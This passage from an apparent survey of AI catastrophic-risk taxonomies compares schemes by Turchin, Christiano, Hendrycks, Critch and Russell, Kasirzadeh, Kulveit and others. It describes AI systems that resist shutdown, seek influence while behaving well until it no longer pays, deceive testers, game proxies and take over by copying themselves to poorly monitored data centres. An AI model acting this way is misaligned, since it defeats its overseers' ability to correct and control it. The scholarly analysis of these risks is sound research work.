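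Later users of the scheme changed the causes more than the stages. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) has a smaller grid for existing systems, with the same two stages but only two causes, "on purpose" and "by mistake". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) kept timing as a category and replaced the four causes with separate questions about who or what acted and whether the outcome was intentional.

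### The AI's power and the kind of agent

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, built a more detailed grid. They considered only catastrophes that kill everyone or end civilisation. One axis is the AI's power, which they expected to grow with time, so it gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. It runs from narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, through "young" AI, which is somewhat more capable than people and has begun to improve itself, to "mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth. The other axis is the kind of agent behind the catastrophe, which indicates whose behaviour preventive measures should try to change:

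| Kind of agency | Example |
|---|---|
| Human error | Someone gives a robot army the wrong command |
| Human terror | A doomsday cult builds an AI weapon |
| People who knowingly take a risk | The owners of an AI company put profit before safety |
| An AI and its makers together | An AI turns everything into paperclips because its goals do not match human values |
| Many agents | Two superintelligent AIs fight a cold war |
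| No agent | An AI that only makes predictions recommends something that looks good but is harmful |

This scheme separates two motives that Yampolskiy's grid combines. A company owner who accepts a small chance of disaster for profit neither intends the disaster nor simply makes a mistake. Measures such as large fines might influence this owner, but would do nothing to stop a terrorist and little to help a programmer who cannot find a bug.

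Turchin and Denkenberger also treated the boundary between human error and machine agency as gradual. While an AI is simple, a fault in its goals counts as its programmers' error. Once it has a model of itself and goals it values for their own sake, "it may be regarded as an autonomous agent". They placed the paperclip machine between the two, as a bad relationship between an AI and its makers, and still blamed safety researchers or the organisation that had failed to do the research. A misprogrammed superintelligence is therefore an agent in its own right but not at fault. They gave no test for when an AI has enough agency to count as autonomous.

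Turchin and Denkenberger's most useful addition is the young AI, which could still be defeated. Its owners might switch it off, or a rival project might finish a stronger machine. They argued that these pressures would affect its behaviour more than its final goal would. A machine that wanted paperclips and a machine that wanted to help people would both begin by seeking safety and power, so they would act in almost the same way. A young AI would also have only crude means, such as provoking a nuclear war or releasing a simple bioweapon, whereas a later machine with its own nanotechnology could probably take over without killing anyone.

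If this is right, an AI of middling ability could be deadlier during its takeover than a superintelligence, and a list with an entry only for superintelligence would leave out that risk. But the argument assumes that a helpful AI would try to take power. An AI that lets its owners switch it off does not have the same reason to take power, so an AI's goals matter at this stage too.

Turchin and Denkenberger also doubted that the first young AI would have much of a head start. They guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and that all of them would succeed within two years of one another, at evenly spaced times. That would put about seven days between successes. A week might be too short to gain a decisive lead, so several AIs could be improving themselves at once and might go to war. The result depends heavily on the guesses, since with ten teams instead of 100, the gap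 would be more than two months.

Turchin and Denkenberger also considered a case they thought unlikely, in which a mature AI stops working. It might have a bug, or it might conclude that its goals are arbitrary and that it has no reason to go on. If it controlled the systems that kept people alive, its failure could kill them even though the superintelligence had good goals.

They acknowledged that real accidents usually combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation to careless operators, but argued that most still have one main contributor and that prevention should focus on it. Their example was the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. They thought the AI clearly needed to become better at recognising pedestrians.

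### The last step in a causal chain

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the same crash to argue almost the opposite. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have saved the victim. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

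Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident encourages this kind of error, because both categories "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain". That step is a person using the technology badly in cases of misuse, and a system behaving in an unintended way in accidents. Policy then concentrates on ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment. These measures may all be worthwhile, but the causal chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

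Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed looking at structure as well as misuse and accidents. By structure they meant the environment and incentives that people face when they make decisions. The test is to imagine changing one person's behaviour. If a terrorist had different motives, or an engineer were more careful, a misuse or an accident might not happen. In many other situations, changing any one person's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

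AI can make war more likely even when it works as its designers intended and nobody misuses it. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing its weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, even a state with purely defensive aims would then have a reason to attack before it lost them. The resulting war need not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented this as a possibility that deserved attention, and left open how plausible it was.

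Incentives, in turn, affect the design of AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from acting "at machine speed". If two rivals both sincerely followed this rule, neither would adopt the weapons first as long as it could see what the other was doing. But a false report that one had started could lead both to deploy weapons that neither wanted.

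The essay does not discuss superintelligence, but its test applies there too. Suppose a company releases a superintelligence without checking its goals properly because a competitor is a month behind. The last step is an accident, and a more careful engineer might have found the fault. But if the careful engineer's company waits and the competitor releases an equally faulty machine a month later, the catastrophe is delayed by only a month. Preventing it would require rules that bind both companies. Within one country, regulation and legal liability can bind them, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that regulators often lack the money and expertise. No authority can impose such rules between countries, so governments have to agree on them.

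Zwetsloot and Dafoe called "structural" a perspective, and it works badly as a third category beside misuse and accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns in its notes that the category would have vague boundaries and that some of the risks it covers are also accidents or misuse. In the online discussion of accident and misuse, Rohin Shah took "structural" to mean that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That definition would exclude the Uber crash, since one could reasonably blame the engineers who disabled the brake or the managers who pressured them.

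The crash does not fully pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test either. If the engineers had left the brake on, this pedestrian might well have lived. The incentives explain why a crash of this kind was likely to happen eventually, at Uber or elsewhere. A purer example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell describe as a harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the American stock market within minutes. People later stepped in and reversed the damage.

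### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two catastrophes that could follow if people fail at "intent alignment", which means building AI that tries to do what its users want. Neither involves a single villainous machine. He called them "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", but he used these terms differently from Bostrom. Christiano's whimper begins in a world like the present one, whereas Bostrom's begins in a posthuman civilisation, and Christiano's bang need not kill everyone.

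The whimper starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the answer takes years to appear and is hard to score. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. People already tend to pursue the measurable version of a goal, and Christiano expected machine learning to make this tendency far stronger.

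At first people notice the problems and correct them with better measures and new rules. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections, and they can train that AI only with another measurable goal. Police systems might reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and advisers might merely convince investors that their money is doing good. A state that tries to slow down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. People do get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that control has been lost.

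The bang comes from systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that understood its situation and wanted influence would have a reason to score well, because good scores lead people to give it more responsibility, and so training would keep it. Testing whether systems seem honest may make matters worse, since it rewards those best at seeming honest.

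Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence-seeking seems common because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals match what its makers want. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending to. However, a system with a roughly correct goal could still improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by caring slightly more about influence.

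For a long time, influence-seeking systems would do useful work, because that is how they gain influence. The danger comes when society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might then cause a few automated systems to fail, which would disrupt others. The influence-seekers would no longer gain by cooperating, because their influence would now depend on having control after the collapse. In another version, there might be no visible collapse, and a military commander would one day find that the automated forces ignore an order.

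Both failures are cases of misalignment, but in the whimper the systems pursue measures that people gave them, while in the bang they pursue influence, which nobody gave them as a goal. The first fits easily under Yampolskiy's "by mistake", while the second is hard to place there for the same reason as the coin-collecting agent. Christiano did not think there was a clean line between a system whose measure has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the measure. The whimper is also structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because correcting one company's AI would leave the competition between companies and states unchanged.

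The two stories differ less in speed than their names suggest. In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers would not realise both stories end with AIs in control of military force. A journalist at *Vox* had read the whimper as people merely becoming irrelevant. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the second story and admitted that the first was misleading about time. He had described the period in which people could still have changed course, but he thought it might last only about a year before robots took over. He wrote that the events of 2048 and 2049 might hardly matter to someone looking back from 2050 at a civilisation that had already enclosed the Sun.

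Shulman also doubted that the world could stay in the whimper scenario for long. He thought that if AI were still fairly well aligned, people would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, and that if they could no longer undo it, they would soon lose control almost completely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to the idea that the slow failure is likely enough to worry about, but treats none as decisive. Christiano himself expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100 per cent of its value.

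The two failures differ more clearly in visibility than in speed. In the whimper, evidence of trouble is everywhere but people cannot agree on what it means, while in the bang, there may be little evidence because the systems behave well until cooperation no longer serves their goals. Christiano expected some smaller failures first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. He also warned that if people became good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to commit to a real solution.

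## Rogue AI beside malicious use, races and organisational failure, from 2023

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, gave AI systems that escape human control a category of their own and set three kinds of human failure beside it. They worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and wrote for a wide audience. Their subject was AI catastrophes in general, from an engineered epidemic to a permanent dystopia or human extinction. Each of their four sources of risk stands for a kind of cause:

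| Source | Kind of cause | Example | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists design a virus with an AI's help | Restricted access to dangerous models; legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Rival armies automate retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war | Safety regulation; international agreements |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A company accidentally leaks a dangerous model | Outside testers; a chief risk officer; better security |
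| Rogue AI | Internal | An AI behaves well until nobody can switch it off | Research on control; keeping AI out of the riskiest uses |

The kinds of cause draw on Yampolskiy's grid, but two of them changed. Yampolskiy used "environmental" for causes like cosmic rays. Hendrycks and colleagues used it for competition between companies and between states, which makes the category far more useful, because laws and treaties can change how people compete. They also moved misprogrammed superintelligence. Yampolskiy had put badly chosen goals under mistakes, but the newer scheme puts accidents under organisational failure and an AI with the wrong goals under rogue AI.

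*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* includes an example under organisational risks that shows how thin the boundary with rogue AI is. Researchers at OpenAI were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text. While tidying the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and overnight the system learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Bostrom's phrase "badly programmed" describes this case exactly, and the same mistake in a superintelligence could have produced a rogue AI.

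### Races and accidents

In an AI race, companies or states adopt unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. Suppose generals think that giving their weapons more autonomy brings a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that holding back brings a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the generals might accept the first risk even if it meant a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. If two rivals each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 per cent.

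A race can also cause a catastrophe even if no AI has faulty goals. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If both sides let machines retaliate automatically, a similar error could start a "flash war" that ends before anyone understands how it began.

Over a longer period, competition would favour AIs with traits that increase their influence at people's expense. An AI that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught, so its owner may lose business to the other's owner. This is close to Bostrom's argument about uploads and machines that compete until little of value remains, but it starts with today's companies instead of a posthuman civilisation.

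Hendrycks and colleagues thought a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. This does not mean they thought rogue AI was unlikely, since a race could end with a rogue AI.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats organisational risks separately because accidents also happen without much competition, so ending the AI race would not end them. The space race had largely faded by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded and killed its crew. Three months later, a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at the state-run Chernobyl nuclear plant. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact. On this view, an AI company has to try to prevent accidents and also keep small ones from growing.

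### Four ways to lose control

Malice, competition and accidents accompany many dangerous technologies, but Hendrycks and colleagues considered rogue AI a risk unique to AI. They discussed proxy gaming, goal drift, power-seeking and deception, and admitted that the mechanisms of rogue AI were more speculative than those of the other risks.

Proxy gaming means exploiting a measurable goal that only approximates the real one. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race, but scored more than it could have by racing properly. This is a case of goal misspecification. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that more intelligent systems would be better at finding such loopholes,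 and that nobody can describe human values precisely enough to close them all.

Another of their examples, software for finding patients who needed extra care, fits less well. It used past medical costs as a measure of illness. Health services spend less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software identified fewer than half of the black patients it should have. The measure was bad, but the software did not search for a loophole in it. A better measure might have solved the problem, whereas a system that searches for loopholes could look for one in the better measure too.

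Goal drift occurs when an AI starts with acceptable goals and they later change. One route is "intrinsification", in which a means becomes an end. People first want money for what it buys, and some come to want it for its own sake. Similarly, an AI that learns from rewards might find that extra computing power usually comes before success, and begin to seek it even when it has no use for it. Goal drift can happen only if the system keeps learning after release, or if developers keep building new systems from old ones. A varied enough test before release could have exposed the agent that ignored the moved coin, because that agent never had the right goal, but no such test can find a goal that a system acquires a year later.

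The argument that AI systems might seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. In an OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to build shelters from nearby objects, although their only reward was for staying hidden. The experiment shows that training can produce useful intermediate goals that nobody asked for, but building a shelter in a game is very different from taking control away from people.

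Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the case for worrying about power-seeking to three premises, which they called plausible but not certain:

- People will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents.
- Perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which people may still want to use.
- Some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

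Even if all three premises are true, the agents might try and fail. The premises support only the paper's stated conclusion, that such AIs could disempower humanity.

Deception could prevent people from noticing the danger in time. Volkswagen programmed cars to produce lower emissions in laboratory tests than on the road, and an AI that knew it was being tested might likewise behave well until the test ended. The 2023 paper's evidence from AI systems was modest. Meta's CICERO, an AI built to play the game Diplomacy, misled its allies, but doing so is often a way to win the game. In another case, researchers used a camera to judge whether a robot had grasped a ball, and the robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. This is also an example of proxy gaming, because the robot exploited a weakness in the measurement.

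The four mechanisms work better as parts of one account than as rival explanations. Proxy gaming or goal drift gives the AI a goal that nobody wanted, power-seeking makes that goal dangerous, and deception hides the danger. In 2002, Bostrom had assumed that a superintelligence with faulty goals would have the power to wipe out humanity. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested how a rogue AI might get that power without nanotechnology, by stealing money, copying itself to poorly monitored data centres, hiring people to do physical work and playing states off against one another.

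### Agents released on purpose

A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. ChaosGPT gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not make long-term plans, break into computers or spread. Hendrycks and colleagues called such agents rogue AIs but classified them under malicious use, presumably because a person chooses to create and release them.

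ChaosGPT was following its operator's instructions, so it was not rogue in the sense of pursuing goals against its operator's intentions. Other releases would be harder to classify. Some people might believe that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and so free a powerful agent without telling it to harm anyone. Others might grow attached to AI companions and demand autonomy for them. The paper also discusses these people under malicious use, although it describes some of them as well-intentioned.

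Hendrycks and colleagues also mention, under rogue AI, a bad actor who creates a power-seeking machine by giving an AI ambitious goals and very little supervision. The person's intentions alone therefore do not determine the heading. The choice seems to depend on whether they were explaining the person's decision or the machine's later behaviour.

### How one source leads to another

In one of the paper's examples, a race leads a company to save money on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone malicious uses it. In another, a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake improvements in general ability for improvements in safety. The company's models then become more capable sooner, its competitors hurry to catch up, and researchers have less time to learn to control the models. The company later releases a powerful system and loses control of it. An arms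 race could make this loss of control deadlier by producing more powerful and autonomous weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues described their four sources as "proximate causes", which normally means the causes closest to the harm. The term suits a terrorist or a rogue AI better than it suits an AI race, because a race often does its damage by making other failures more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made the same argument about structural factors.

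Anyone who adds up separate estimates for the four sources will therefore count some catastrophes more than once. Suppose that, out of 100 catastrophes, 60 involve a race, 50 involve a rogue AI and 40 involve both. Adding the first two numbers gives 110, although only 70 catastrophes involve either. The overlap is less of a problem for prevention, because removing one cause can be enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the first example, better security would have stopped the leak even if the race had continued.

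### A decision tree without rogue AI

In the same month, Critch and Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy with no category for rogue AI. They thought that most papers on the largest risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to cover harm from many interacting systems as well. Their decision tree is about accountability. It starts with AI technology that has led to harm on the scale of a whole society, and every question concerns the technology's creators:

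| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Next question |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Next question |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Next question |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Next question |
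| Were they acting mainly for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Type 6: state weaponisation |

Short stories illustrate the first four types. In a story for type 2, a chatbot that gives advice about stress does well in a six-month trial, and more than half of people in their twenties then come to use it. It often tells them to get some distance from whatever is troubling them. Groups of friends receive the same advice, which makes it more persuasive, and many of them leave their jobs or colleges together.

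In a story for type 3, an email assistant gets more approval when it makes its users nervous about other people. It gradually makes much of the population distrustful, although its makers expected it to help. In the story for type 4, a company's automatic testing system finds that it can attract users by making them create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. The technical fault is much the same, and Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call both proxy gaming. But in the second story, some employees complain and the company carries on because its strategy is profitable.

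That difference affects the remedy. For type 3, Critch and Russell discuss AI systems that start out uncertain about what people want and learn this from how people behave. For type 4, they say that safe methods are not enough unless the industry is required to use them, so they call for regulation, outside scrutiny and AI systems that auditors can understand.

A misprogrammed superintelligence could belong to any of the six types in Critch and Russell's decision tree. Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is type 2 if it began as a research prototype that nobody expected to matter, type 3 if its makers expected large benefits and little danger, and type 4 if they expected a substantial risk and went ahead without intending harm. Critch and Russell discuss the usual alignment problems under type 3, including systems that deceive their users or prevent users from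 switching them off.

Type 4 may fit a machine built after 2023 better. The *TASRA* paper opens with a public statement, signed a few weeks earlier by leading AI scientists and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An executive who signed it and then built a misprogrammed superintelligence could hardly say that the danger was unforeseen. But if the executive had believed that this particular machine was safe, the case would be type 3. "Indifference" also seems the wrong word for a company that recognised the risk, spent heavily on reducing it and failed, but the tree has no question about how hard the creators tried.

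If many companies and volunteers each contributed part of the machine, perhaps no single group is accountable, and the case is type 1. If an army builds a superintelligence to destroy an enemy but it destroys everyone, the case is type 6, because the makers intended to harm somebody. If a criminal gang made the same mistake, the case would be type 5. These classifications depend on the makers rather than on how the machine's goals went wrong.

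The focus on creators also makes ordinary misuse hard to classify. Under type 5, Critch and Russell consider criminals who adapt the software of delivery drones so that the drones carry explosives. The software's original creators intended no harm, so the case would fall under an earlier type in the tree unless the criminals also count as creators. The category of malicious use avoids this problem because it covers anyone who uses an AI to cause harm.

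The tree is more useful for deciding whom to hold responsible or which rules to change, but an engineer who wants to know why a machine behaved as it did would learn more by studying proxy gaming and the other mechanisms of rogue AI.

A story for type 1, "The Production Web", describes a catastrophe with no obvious moment of failure. Companies adopt management software, which soon replaces most managers. Automated companies work faster than others and prefer to trade with one another. Eventually mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies can supply one another with everything they need, without human workers. Most people live better at first, but the companies later use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. By then, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down easily.

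### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Speed became a criterion again with the distinction between decisive risks, which arrive in one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which build up from many smaller disruptions. Kasirzadeh compares these risks using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another.

In the decisive case, a single superintelligence is the source of trouble, and its influence reaches every important system. Each success makes the next one easier. For instance, gaining computing power helps it acquire still more. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb a few parts of society. The disturbances spread and reinforce one another until society can no longer correct itself.

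Kasirzadeh's main illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

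In this story, damage builds up slowly before a sudden collapse. In Bostrom's 2002 typology, the collapse would be a bang or a crunch, depending on whether anyone survived. Criminals, governments and companies do much of the harm, and the attackers of the power grids are unidentified, so the collapse does not require a rogue AI.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

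A second objection is that many small harms accumulate in ways too complicated to predict. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as realistic and proposes simulations and monitoring to detect when society is approaching a critical threshold. This is a reasonable research programme, but the paper leaves open where the thresholds lie. Until someone locates them, it will be hard to tell a society close to collapse from one coping with many problems.

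The two kinds of risk would need different institutions. For superintelligence, Kasirzadeh suggests central international controls like those against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating damage, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Gradual disempowerment

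Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that requires no sudden takeover or collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people to function, and that AI could remove this dependence.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of economic output, and payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent for over a century. Companies try to please people who have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose both their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce.

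States could change in a similar way. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reasons to educate them and listen to them. Governments funded by oil have weaker reasons to do so, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI profits. Human soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, but automated forces might not. In culture, a harmful ideology has always needed living people to spread it, which limits how much it can harm them, but that limit disappears if AIs spread ideas among themselves.

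Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever while machines make most decisions and most economic activity has nothing to do with human needs. In the absolute form, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Early signs could be misleading, because in a simple model in the paper, wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them.

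In this account, companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors and states adopt it to keep up with rivals, until together they produce an outcome that none of them chose. This can happen even if every AI obeys its owner. In Christiano's slow failure, by contrast, AIs pursue measures that differ from what their users want. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, so this danger would remain even if no superintelligence were misprogrammed.

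"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Bostrom's whimper as an earlier version of its idea, since both involve competition that erodes what people value. By Bostrom's definition, however, gradual disempowerment is not a whimper, because it begins before a posthuman civilisation exists. It is a crunch if people survive but never advance, and possibly a shriek if the automated civilisation counts as posthuman. If people slowly die out, it fits none of Bostrom's categories, because his 2002 typology has no category for slow extinction.

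The schemes from 2023 can accommodate the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, who recognise it in the production web, which is type 1 in *TASRA*. Hendrycks and colleagues place a similar story about an automated economy under AI races. But they also describe, under rogue AI, people who gradually hand control to AIs that begin to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. The two stories could look the same until the AIs misbehave.

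Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, that there is an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to artificial general intelligence and dies out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. His estimate is a personal judgement and depends on many uncertain steps, including whether people would fail to change course in time.

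### Whether people would resist

People might use one institution to correct another. If AI companies took most of the income, for example, voters could make the government tax them and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this may only move the problem. Citizens would depend more on the state for their income, while the state, funded by taxes on AI, would depend less on its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If one country gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence, less cautious countries may become more powerful.

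The reply shows that redistribution carries a risk, but not that it would fail. Pensioners in many democracies live partly on state payments and still have considerable political influence. Their position may not be a reliable guide, though, because they live in societies that still need human workers, soldiers and officials.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to both gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario. Jedlička argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it down, such as organised opposition, so society slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight. Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. In the same way, fear of advanced AI could cause political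 upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

The criticism is partly fair. In Kasirzadeh's account, governments respond to citizens who resist surveillance by imposing more of it. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why resistance might fail, including AI surveillance that lets a state stop protests before they become effective. But they believe people can still change course, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AIs may own and stronger democratic institutions.

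Adding conflict to these scenarios would not necessarily make them safer. Opposition might preserve people's influence over companies and governments, but a violent struggle over AI could also cause an already weakened society to collapse.

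## Categories used by governments, laboratories and risk databases

From late 2023, governments and AI companies used categories of AI risk to plan meetings, divide up research and decide which dangers to test for. Their lists are shorter than most academic ones. Nearly all of the government and company lists include an AI that escapes human control, but they name this risk differently and group it with different risks.

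### From Bletchley Park to the EU's code of practice

The British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on two kinds of risk from the most advanced AI. Misuse risks included AI-assisted biological attacks and cyberattacks. Loss-of-control risks came from advanced systems that people would want to align with their values and intentions. These categories resemble the older division into misuse and accident, but loss of control is much narrower than accident because it excludes events such as a self-driving car crash.

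The governments at the summit issued the Bletchley Declaration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the declaration's main concerns as misuse, issues of control, and cybersecurity. This list mixes two ways of sorting risks. Misuse and loss of control describe how harm comes about, while cybersecurity is an area in which it happens, so a hacker who uses AI to attack a hospital fits under both misuse and cybersecurity.

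The same governments commissioned the series of scientific assessments to which the 2026 report belongs. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three categories:

- Malicious use covers criminal content such as scams and blackmail, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

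Loss of control is therefore classed as a malfunction, along with a chatbot getting its facts wrong. This makes sense if a malfunction is anything an AI does that its makers did not intend. But the word also suggests a machine that works badly, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal might work extremely well. It would become more dangerous with the same gains in reliability that would improve the chatbot.

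Loss of control is also an outcome that can have several causes. Someone could deliberately release a powerful agent that nobody can then stop, which would involve both malicious use and loss of control. The report acknowledges that its categories overlap, and some of its evidence bears on more than one of them. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release, whether they are worried about criminals or about the model itself.

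The 2026 report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the 2025 edition included, because it narrows the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The omissions do not imply a judgment that these problems had become less important.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

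In EU law, "systemic" has a different meaning and refers to risks from very capable models whose effects could spread widely through the market or society. Loss of control is thus a systemic risk in the EU's code but a malfunction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Job losses are a systemic risk in the report but are not among the four systemic risks listed in the code. Anyone comparing the two documents therefore has to look at the individual risks and ignore the headings.

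Companies had already begun to act on such categories. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That year, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Most of this work was still voluntary.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

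Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind planned to prevent harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. They grouped risks that call for similar remedies. In practice this meant asking who, if anyone, has bad intentions:

| Area | What happens | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | Training the AI to refuse; vetting users; monitoring; protecting the model from theft |
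| Misalignment | An AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | Better oversight during training; limiting and watching the AI as if it were an untrusted employee |
| Mistakes | An AI causes harm without knowing that it will | More capable AI; automatic checks on its actions; gradual release |
| Structural risks | People, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not be enough | New norms and institutions |

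The difference between misalignment and mistakes depends on what it means for an AI to "know" something. Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly. They ask whether the reason for a harmful output is intrinsic (present in the AI or its training) or extrinsic (in the outside world). The AI need not be able to state an intrinsic reason, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity.

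Suppose an AI jokes about death to someone at a funeral. If nobody told the AI about the funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic, and the joke is a mistake. Now suppose an AI praises an argument because the user said they like it. It may have learned to do this because people rated it higher in training when it agreed with them. The reason is intrinsic, so this is misalignment. A perfect examination of the model would reveal only the second fault.

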